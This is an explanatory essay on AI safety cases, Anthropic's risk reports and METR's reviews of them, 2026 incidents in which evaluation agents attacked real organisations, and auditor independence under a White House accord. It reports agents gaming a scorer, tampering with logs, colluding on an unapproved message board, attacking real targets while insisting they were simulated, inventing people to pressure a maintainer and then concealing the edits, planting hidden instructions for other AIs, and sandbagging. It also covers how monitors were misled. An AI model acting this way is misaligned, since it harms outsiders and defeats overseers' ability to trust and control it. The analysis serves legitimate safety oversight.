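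Feakins and colleagues also criticise how frontier safety cases define danger. Some count only catastrophes, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Safety engineers identify a hazard first and judge its severity separately. If a developer gives a model the wrong goal, the hazard exists before anyone knows how much damage it will do. A team that waits for harm to reach a catastrophic threshold could miss an earlier warning that involves much less harm.

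A third fault, which the reviewers also found in DeepMind's tree, appears in a published template on cyberattacks. The template's claim that an AI system poses no risk of new attacks rests directly on evidence, without an argument to connect them. Feakins and colleagues add that none of the frontier safety-case work they list had undergone formal peer review.

Their alternative is less developed than their criticism. It is a diagram that divides the safeguards against deceptive models and against weapons-related knowledge into development, deployment and later monitoring. They concede that many quantitative methods from other industries may not work for frontier AI. Their example of reducing risk is a training method that lowered measured scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent, and they suggest that the developer might accept the rest as residual risk. But 1 per cent of the model's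 actions could be a very large number, and they don't estimate how much harm those actions would cause.

Feakins and colleagues quote Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who argues that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should instead concentrate on collecting evidence and publish risk reports. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already consists of gathering evidence about risk throughout development, and that his criticism applies only to the version AI developers have adopted.

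## Anthropic's risk reports and their outside reviews

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already publishes risk reports of the kind Greenblatt prefers. Each report describes what the company's models can do, how they tend to behave and which safeguards surround them, then states how much risk of catastrophe remains. By catastrophe, Anthropic means harm on the scale of a threat to humanity's existence or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework, has required the reports since its third version took effect in February 2026. Anthropic now promises one every three to six months.

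A report covers every model that is public on a chosen date, plus internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than those already covered. Anthropic must at least consider whether the models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, whether misaligned models could do harm in high-stakes settings, and whether AI could automate research so fully that dangerous technology arrives very quickly. It must also explain why the benefits justify the risks.

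### From abilities and safeguards to a level of risk

Anthropic (2025) first tried the format in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4. The pilot examined nine pathways for sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, Anthropic uses Claude to help build the next Claude, so a misaligned model might tamper with its successor's training data.

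Anthropic based its argument on three claims. Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of work on its own. On such tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to. It was also unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

For each pathway, Anthropic then asked how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its tendencies, and the company's ability to detect and respond to trouble. To escape and run itself elsewhere, a model would have to act competently for a long time, so the model's unreliability was reassuring. Leaking company secrets might take only one action. Anthropic was least able to rule out that pathway, though it was also the furthest from a catastrophe.

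Google DeepMind had based its safety case on inability alone. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the pilot, Bowman (2025) said that current models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. The analysis took six months and used information from hundreds of people.

The argument in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims. One is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Another is that safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. Most of the reassurance about this worst case therefore comes from the judgement that the misalignment doesn't exist. Anthropic supports that judgement with its experience of earlier models, its knowledge of how it trained these ones, and its alignment tests.

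### From "very low" to "low"

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed parts of each main report.

| Anthropic's report | Risk Anthropic stated | Outside review published |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot on Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | Sabotage: very low but not negligible | 28 October 2025 |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Sabotage: very low but not negligible | 12 March 2026 |
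| Risk report, February 2026 | Automated research: very low | 8 May 2026 |
| Risk report, August 2026 | Misalignment: low | 20 October 2026 |
| Risk report, August 2026 | Automated research: low | 5 November 2026 |

Between the main reports, Anthropic also published an *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April.

When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August, it acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". It also lost some confidence in its rating for automated research because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", according to a story carried by Webull. A saturated test can't measure further improvement because scores are already at or near the maximum.

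One rating worsened because a safeguard had not worked as Anthropic believed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, describes how the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests or answers, and revised an earlier assessment of weapons risk. A risk report therefore needs evidence that each safeguard is running and that it works when it runs.

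### Whether a review could delay a release

All five reviews appeared after Anthropic had put the models into use, so none could have delayed their deployment. The policy also doesn't give reviewers the power to delay a deployment. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether an assessment is adequate and what to deploy. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic hopes that reviewers will eventually finish before the board's review.

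Outside review is compulsory only if Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the redactions prevent readers from judging the report's conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, can also request a review. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August report, so METR's reviews of that report went beyond what the policy required.

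Anthropic may start using a model internally before it publishes an analysis of the model's risks, because it has 30 days to publish after determining that the model is significantly riskier than those it has publicly analysed. This matters because several of the sabotage pathways involve internal use.

METR did complete a smaller check before one release, testing Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks in June (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, and the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In this quick test of ability, METR did not examine the rest of Anthropic's safety argument.

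### What METR saw and what it doubted

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied an unredacted draft, samples of test data and a critique by its own stress-testing team. The public version left out details of how the company trains its models and how they differ between generations. METR thought these redactions were reasonable. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only "mostly" agreed that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning and lacked dangerous goals.

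The review's clearest achievement was correcting a factual mistake. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not pushed the model to make its chain of thought look harmless. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first replied that this pressure from training was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised the report.

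Anthropic dealt with many other criticisms. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new. But METR interviewed only one employee to test Anthropic's answers, and it could not verify the company's estimates of the computing power behind each model. Anthropic had the right to review the text before publication but made no changes.

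Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Opus 4.6. METR again accepted the overall conclusion but said it was "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. It also objected that the main evidence for a limit on the model's abilities was a small staff survey.

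Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught.

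Anthropic used a staff survey again in the February 2026 *Risk Report*, as evidence that its models could not automate research. METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the rating because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. The original decision may still have been poorly supported when it was made, even if later evidence supports its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes to the public report, and METR wrote an updated review to cover them.

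METR's two reviews of the August report differed greatly in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report, and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after the company's feedback and kept all their conclusions.

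METR had extensive access to other private data when reviewing the section on automated research. Anthropic had judged that its models did not meet its threshold for additional safeguards. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

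Such thresholds are hard to judge even with good access. Under Anthropic's policy, one sign of automated AI research is that the pace of progress has doubled, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. If ordinary progress multiplies a model's effective computing power by 9 in a year, doubled progress multiplies it by 81. An assessor has to compare the actual pace with the pace people would have achieved without much help from AI, which nobody can observe directly.

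Readers outside the company can check little of this later work. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers advance faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. The pilot had only small redactions, so the public has had to take more of METR's reasoning on trust as METR has gained access.

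### When a model recognises a test

A model may recognise a test and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This is a problem even for an assessor with complete access. Suppose a model completes 3,000 tests without misbehaving. By the rule for reactor software, assessors could be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves less than once in 1,000 cases. But if it recognised 90 per cent of the tests and always behaves well when it does, only 300 of them provide evidence about real use. Assessors could then be 95 per cent confident only that it misbehaves less than once in 100 cases.

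Nobody knows how often a model suspects it is being tested, because counting how often it writes this gives only a minimum. METR argued in 2025 that a model could learn during training to recognise tests without putting the thought into words. Anthropic had already seen warning signs in two newer models, and expected that models in the near future might be able to subvert many of its alignment tests.

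By 2026, evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, had become METR's main disagreement with Anthropic about Opus 4.6. Anthropic had relied on artificial scenarios, including ones that tempted the model to misbehave, without analysing in depth how the model's behaviour changed when it recognised them. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which made it suspect that there was more. In the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

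Anthropic uses Claude to help assess new versions of Claude, so a model could also weaken the evidence for its successor's safety by doing poor work without saying so. One of the pathways in Anthropic's reports is a model quietly doing poor safety research.

For the pilot, Anthropic told Opus 4 to perform worse on purpose in machine-learning research tasks without letting a weaker monitor catch it. The model generally either sabotaged the work so obviously that the monitor could catch it or did it adequately. Anthropic was not highly confident that it had brought out the model's full ability. A test in which researchers ask for poor work also can't show whether a model would do it unasked.

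### Ways to check the tests

One remedy, which METR recommended in 2025, is to measure how well a model can distinguish tests from real use, preferably after training it to do so as well as possible. If the model still can't tell them apart, its good behaviour in tests is much better evidence of how it will behave in real use. But the result would apply only to the kinds of test used, and the training might not bring out the model's full ability to tell the difference.

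Researchers can also train a hidden flaw into a model and see whether auditors find it. METR liked the approach but thought the flaws in Anthropic's early trials were too easy to find, because they were broad, common and easily triggered. Anthropic has since tested whether its pre-release audits would catch a model that openly sabotages work. A model that sabotages work rarely and carefully would be harder to catch.

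Evidence from real use avoids part of the problem. METR (2026) wrote that it was more confident about Opus 4.6 because the model had been public for weeks without a major incident. This evidence comes too late to inform the decision to release a model, and chats with the public may reveal little about how the model behaves with access to Anthropic's own systems. A limited release could provide some of the evidence earlier, if the company sets the conditions for a wider release in advance.

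Monitoring a model's written reasoning could help too, if training has not taught the model to disguise it. After Opus 4, Anthropic moved away from training that might have this effect. Even so, written reasoning sometimes omits things that influenced the model's answer.

Safeguards outside the model depend less on predicting its behaviour. For example, if a person must approve every change to the training data, a misaligned model can't alter the data alone. But that person still has to notice a harmful change among the harmless ones. Anthropic claims only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to contain the worst kind of misalignment, which suggests that safeguards can't yet replace evidence about the model.

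### What "low" leaves out

Anthropic does not attach probabilities to its ratings. In the pilot, it explained that it did not understand the pathways to catastrophe well enough to agree on a precise estimate. This is a reasonable objection to publishing a single number, because readers can mistake a figure built from guesses for a measurement. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case tried to assign probabilities but also ended up using verbal grades.

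But readers can interpret the words very differently. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean a one in 1,000 chance that a model has severe hidden misalignment, and "somewhat likely" to mean an 80 per cent chance that safeguards would contain it. For that reader, the chance of severe hidden misalignment that safeguards fail to contain is one in 5,000. Another reader takes the same words to mean one in 20 and 60 per cent, and gets one in 50. Both accept everything Anthropic wrote, but their estimates differ by a factor of 100.

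The reviewers' wording is also loose. METR's 2025 review called the risk "low" in the summary and "very low" in the main text. A year later, Anthropic used a change from "very low" to "low" to tell the public that the risk from misalignment had risen.

Anthropic also sets no numerical limit on the risk it will tolerate. Uncertainty doesn't explain that omission, because a company or a government can choose a limit before it has the evidence to estimate the risk. British nuclear inspectors treat a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people as the threshold of unacceptable risk, though most people would call that chance "very low".

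Anthropic avoids a firm commitment because of competition. Under its earlier policy, it promised to reduce the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It now argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. If Anthropic's decision to continue depends heavily on comparing its risks with those of other developers, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had based important decisions on, and that the new policy is designed around flexibility.

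The competitive argument might justify continuing despite a high risk, but not leaving "high" undefined, since a company could state a limit, exceed it and explain why. METR's more modest complaint, in its review of the Opus 4.6 report, was that Anthropic never indicated how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against its claim that the model had no dangerous goals. Anthropic could address this without estimating the chance of a catastrophe, for example by committing to raise its rating after any confirmed attempt by a model to tamper with training data.

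## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

Assessors usually test whether an AI agent could carry out a cyberattack by giving it a practice computer to break into and hiding a piece of data there for it to find. They switch off the filters that would block such work in public versions of the model. In 2026, agents in three sets of these tests acted against real organisations. OpenAI ran one set, Anthropic ran another using exercises from an outside partner, and the British government's AI Security Institute ran the third. DeepMind's safety case and Anthropic's risk reports use test results as evidence about a model, but in these incidents the tests put outsiders at risk.

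### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Their task was ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises marked by a program called the scorer. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated together. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), by one of the investigators, summarises what they found. Within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheating, and some tried to tamper with logs.

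Each agent had its own sandbox, but about 1,200 of them communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

The Decoder reported OpenAI's early explanation that the agents were trying to steal solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked. The difference affects the remedy, because moving the answers somewhere safer would not have addressed the second aim.

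An assessor who reviewed this test beforehand would have needed evidence that the sandboxes could contain an agent with the skills under test. The test measured how well agents find weaknesses in software, and a sandbox is software that may have weaknesses, so the better a model does, the less anyone should trust the sandbox. The assessor would also have had to check that the agents were isolated from one another as well as from the internet. No messages should pass between sandboxes, so a monitor could have stopped the test at the first one without judging whether it was harmful.

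Investigators reconstruct an agent's behaviour from its transcript, the log of its reasoning and actions. According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, so software that the agent can't reach should keep the log. The volume of messages was also an obstacle, since the investigators had six days on site and reading the whole board at one minute per message would take one person almost 1,200 hours.

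The journalist Elizabeth Greenberg reported that OpenAI slowed the training of some models for two weeks while it improved its safeguards, and that it held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI also narrowed some access permissions, removed several internal applications and better isolated its highest-risk work from the web.

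### Anthropic's simulated exercises on the real internet

OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August and published a longer assessment in September.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
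|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence |
| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts | Investigated, wrongly concluded that it was on a copy of the internet, later realised its mistake and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Copied user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
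| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |

The same partner built all four evaluations. Every prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the model could attack.

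The sentence about having no internet access was harmless as long as it was true. Once the isolation failed, it gave the model a reason to treat real companies as part of the test. This made the model's own caution a weaker backup in exactly the situation where it would be needed. An assessor could have easily caught the mistake by running an ordinary program inside the test environment, before the model started, to try to reach an outside address.

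Nobody stopped the runs while they were harming outsiders, although each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. Anthropic found the first three incidents afterwards by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, so the fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged and found nothing else as severe. This is reassuring, but Anthropic's own model did most of the reading. METR has since agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

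In March, METR was more confident about Opus 4.6 because the model had been public for weeks without a major incident. But in the January incident, an early version had already broken into outside systems during testing, and neither METR nor Anthropic knew. A lack of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence until someone has searched the records.

Two of the models tried to stop. The research model succeeded, but the early version of Opus 4.6 had no working way to abandon its task. A test plan should therefore give the agent a way to end the run and alert a person, though testers can't rely on the agent to use it.

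### Whether to blame the set-up or the model

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. TechSpot quotes its phrase "failure of operational security". The company reasoned that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated, as Claude repeatedly wrote in its reasoning. In September Anthropic withdrew this judgement and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

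Anthropic now judges that the models were misaligned in two ways. They interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and they were reckless, meaning they were willing to risk harm to complete a narrow task.

The best support comes from experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through an incident and altered the evidence in front of it. When they made it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw only a single piece of the evidence were much more likely to recognise that the system was real, so the model could evidently interpret the evidence when it had no task to finish.

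Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. A written list of permitted targets might have prevented that incident, but would probably have done less to restrain Mythos 5. The research model decided to stop, but it continued in most replays, which makes its decision less reassuring.

Anthropic still thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is compatible with its finding of misalignment, since the incidents may have required both an open connection and a model willing to use it. The two faults need different fixes, because closing the connection makes that test safe but leaves the model reckless wherever else it is used, including by customers who give it real credentials. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing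 Claude to attack anything. That may be right, but the company's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

The company has since rebuilt parts of the incidents as tests. In one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, against roughly 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in the test but not in the original incident. The 30 per cent rate could therefore overstate the danger, or it could reflect the same tendency to believe what is convenient that caused the original incident.

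Anthropic also checked whether its current monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors reliably blocked the behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's false conclusion that everything was simulated. This is a common-cause failure, in which one error defeats both the model's caution and the safeguard meant to catch its mistakes. A monitor would be harder to mislead if it judged the network traffic without reading the model's explanation.

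### The British institute's test

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. Unlike Anthropic, it deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and show what a capable attacker might do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

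In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make that activity look harmless. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents, but the same model evidently could conceal its actions in another setting.

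The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. The safeguard that worked was an outsider who had not agreed to take part in a test and did not know it was happening. AISI acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

AISI had not told the agents what they must not do online, according to Pinsent Masons, which cites the institute's technical report. It had previously been unclear whether models with alignment training needed such instructions. The test therefore relied on the model's conduct as a safeguard, without evidence that this would work under pressure. Mistakes in some prompts created considerable pressure by making it appear to the agent that the challenge had no permitted solution. These mistakes explain only part of the behaviour, since agents also exceeded their task in some runs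 with correct instructions.

On 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. This was a warning, because cheating in a test shows that an agent ignores the tester's intentions when they get in the way, though it doesn't prove that the agent will deceive strangers outside the test.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the agents' activity had begun on 25 July, so it could have affected outsiders for up to three days. The alert came from general security monitoring, and the evaluation itself was not monitored as it ran.

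Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five, included an action against outsiders. If each run carried that risk, ten closely supervised trial runs would have had about an 89 per cent chance of revealing the problem. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. A first agent starting with nothing might therefore misbehave less often. The formula for testing reactor software assumes that no test affects another, but the open internet connection that broke the containment also allowed these runs to affect each other.

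AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes. Staff now have to justify internet access for each evaluation and restrict it closely, instead of granting it by default. New monitoring can flag or block an action while the test is running. AISI has also redesigned evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its task, and checks that every task has a permitted solution. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its evaluations. It described this as the first phase of the work.

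The first change extends an existing practice. AISI already restricted network access closely in all its evaluations except those that instructed agents to attack something. It had accepted the risk for earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Boeing gave the same flight-control function more authority without a new assessment, whereas AISI gave a more capable agent the same authority as its predecessors. Permission for a test should therefore name the model it covers and expire when a more capable one becomes available.

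Newer models do not always behave better. Anthropic's newer models improved in the company's reconstructed tests, but AISI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

### Permission before the first run

All these agents were acting in the world before anyone had decided to release them, or in a configuration that nobody intended to release, so a review before public release would have come too late. A test with live connections, or a company's own use of a new model, is already a deployment because the system can affect people outside. If the hospital tests its patching agent on spare machines but overlooks a cable connecting them to the wards, the agent is deployed on the wards and needs authorisation for that, even if the project plan calls it a test.

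Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. They report that Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its announcement. They add that laws in California and New York already require developers to plan for the risks of internal use.

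The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic introduced before agents based on the model came into wider use in the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. This is unsurprising, since some of the runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted longer than 24 hours, too long for such a review to cover in full. The institute wants companies to rely more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. These would help, provided each stage begins with limits strict enough to contain a model whose behaviour is still unknown.

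There is an awkward circularity here, because developers run tests to find out whether a model is dangerous, and so can't have the results before they authorise the tests. They can avoid it by basing the first permission on containment. The argument would then be that even a capable and badly behaved model could not reach outsiders from this environment, and the evidence would come from attacks on the environment by people or by older models. AISI's experience suggests what such an argument has to cover:

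- which outside systems the agent can reach, and who checked this
- what would still protect outsiders if the agent ignored its instructions
- how soon a monitor would notice an action outside the task
- who can end the run at any hour, without asking the team that wants the results

Strict containment makes tests less realistic. An agent without internet access may fail at a task that a real attacker would manage, and the developer could then release a model that is more dangerous than it appeared. Testers can restore some realism by copying the tools an agent needs into the sandbox beforehand. If an ability shows up only on the live internet, someone has to weigh the value of measuring it against the risk to people who never agreed to the test.

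OpenAI would start even earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI treats that as an aspiration and expects it to be hard to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. The proposal partly answers Feakins and colleagues' complaint that AI safety cases begin only when the model is finished. But it would do little if the team that wants to continue training also judged the documentation.

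On 12 October, AISI took a similar view of timing in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which argues that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems, especially as risks now emerge during development. AISI plans to work with developers on the technical controls it considers most urgent, and hopes that the resulting best practice will inform formal standards. Its own incident makes it a credible source of advice on containment, but it is not seeking to impose requirements, so a developer in a hurry could choose not to follow that advice.

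### When someone else takes over the system

In these incidents the danger came from the agent itself, but an assessor also has to ask whether an attacker could take control of a system that already has authority.

In the British incident, the agent planted hidden instructions where it thought other AI systems might read and obey them, and sent people messages meant to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. An organisation whose coding assistant followed such instructions could have been attacked through its own software, even if the assistant had passed every test of its intentions.

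Access to the model itself also needs protection. Unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through an outside contractor, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). Restricting a dangerous model to trusted organisations protects it only as well as their least secure supplier does. Deeper access for outside assessors lets them find more, but it also gives attackers another way in.

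An organisation's own AI tool can give thieves a way in even if the thieves use no AI themselves. For example, if a cryptocurrency exchange lets an AI tool operate its internal systems, thieves could trick an employee into giving them control of it. An assessment of the exchange's tool might find this weakness, but studying what AI can do for attackers would miss it.

Such an assessment can begin by assuming that the attacker has already succeeded. The assessor lists what the tool's credentials allow it to do, then multiplies its maximum rate of action by the time staff need to notice and stop it. If the hospital's patching agent is limited to restarting five pumps an hour and technicians need two hours to react, a hijacker could restart ten. Without a limit, the hijacker could restart every pump in the building before anyone responds. The limit must be enforced by separate software that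 the agent's credentials can't change, because an attacker who controls the agent would otherwise remove it first.

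## The White House accord and the independence of auditors

On 29 September 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, President Donald Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the accord applies to today's models.

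The document is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises the four layers of control that companies should set up if they train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, during both training and deployment. They also stop models from hacking into systems or entering them in unintended ways.
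- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Large companies already check their financial accounts in much the same way. But their auditors apply accounting rules that the companies didn't write, and in the US an oversight board inspects the auditors of listed companies. The accord has the same layers but no such rules and no such board.

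The accord is also voluntary. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump described it as "morally binding". He also told reporters that it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models, which is difficult to reconcile with a plan that relies on outside auditors. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

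The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December, after the companies met its AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The White House set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

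The companies therefore have to hire auditors at least a month before their internal standards are due. An auditor could use that time to press for standards specific enough to test, but would then be checking rules it had helped to write. The board committee may also meet before it has any findings, since even a short audit takes weeks.

### What makes an auditor independent

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI controls. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality. The article discloses that Desai sells the services she recommends. Her remedies, such as accreditation and minimum qualifications, would suit an established firm like hers,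 which is a reason to examine them carefully, but Mascellino's summary of the accord doesn't define independence either.

The most detailed attempt to supply one, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), came out eight months before the accord. It proposes that outside auditors with access to confidential information check AI companies' safety and security claims. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues have interests too, since several of them work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems.

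Money is the obvious threat to independence. Banning higher pay for favourable results doesn't remove it, because the auditor still wants to be hired again. Other professions often treat a client as a risk to independence once it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees. There are too few frontier AI companies for this rule to work easily. A firm whose only income was equal fees from auditing all six signatories would get about 17 per cent from each.

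Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, business customers or a fund run by a regulator could pay instead, or that the industry could pay a levy to an independent body. They don't recommend one over the others, because there is little evidence about how well the options work. The six signatories could try the levy without waiting for a law, by paying into a common fund and letting someone else choose the auditors.

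A company that sets the scope of its audit can obtain a report that is accurate but misleading. The auditor might examine the public version of a model while staff use a more capable one with wider permissions, or approve a configuration that the company changes a week later. The agents that attacked real organisations in 2026 were running in tests with their usual filters off, so an audit limited to public products would have missed them. Auditors need to choose their own tests and widen the scope when they find something unexpected.

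Auditors also need to be able to publish what they find. Evaluators of frontier models mostly work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and some developers don't disclose who their evaluators are. METR's reviews of Anthropic are unusually open, although Anthropic could have vetoed at least one of them. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and a summary to the public, with the auditor confirming that the summary is fair. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

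Desai adds that an assessor's objectivity is doubtful if the same firm helped design the controls. Some involvement in design is hard to avoid completely, because a useful auditor points out faults and the company then repairs them. A workable rule might allow the auditor to report that a monitor misses a certain attack, but require someone else to design the new monitor.

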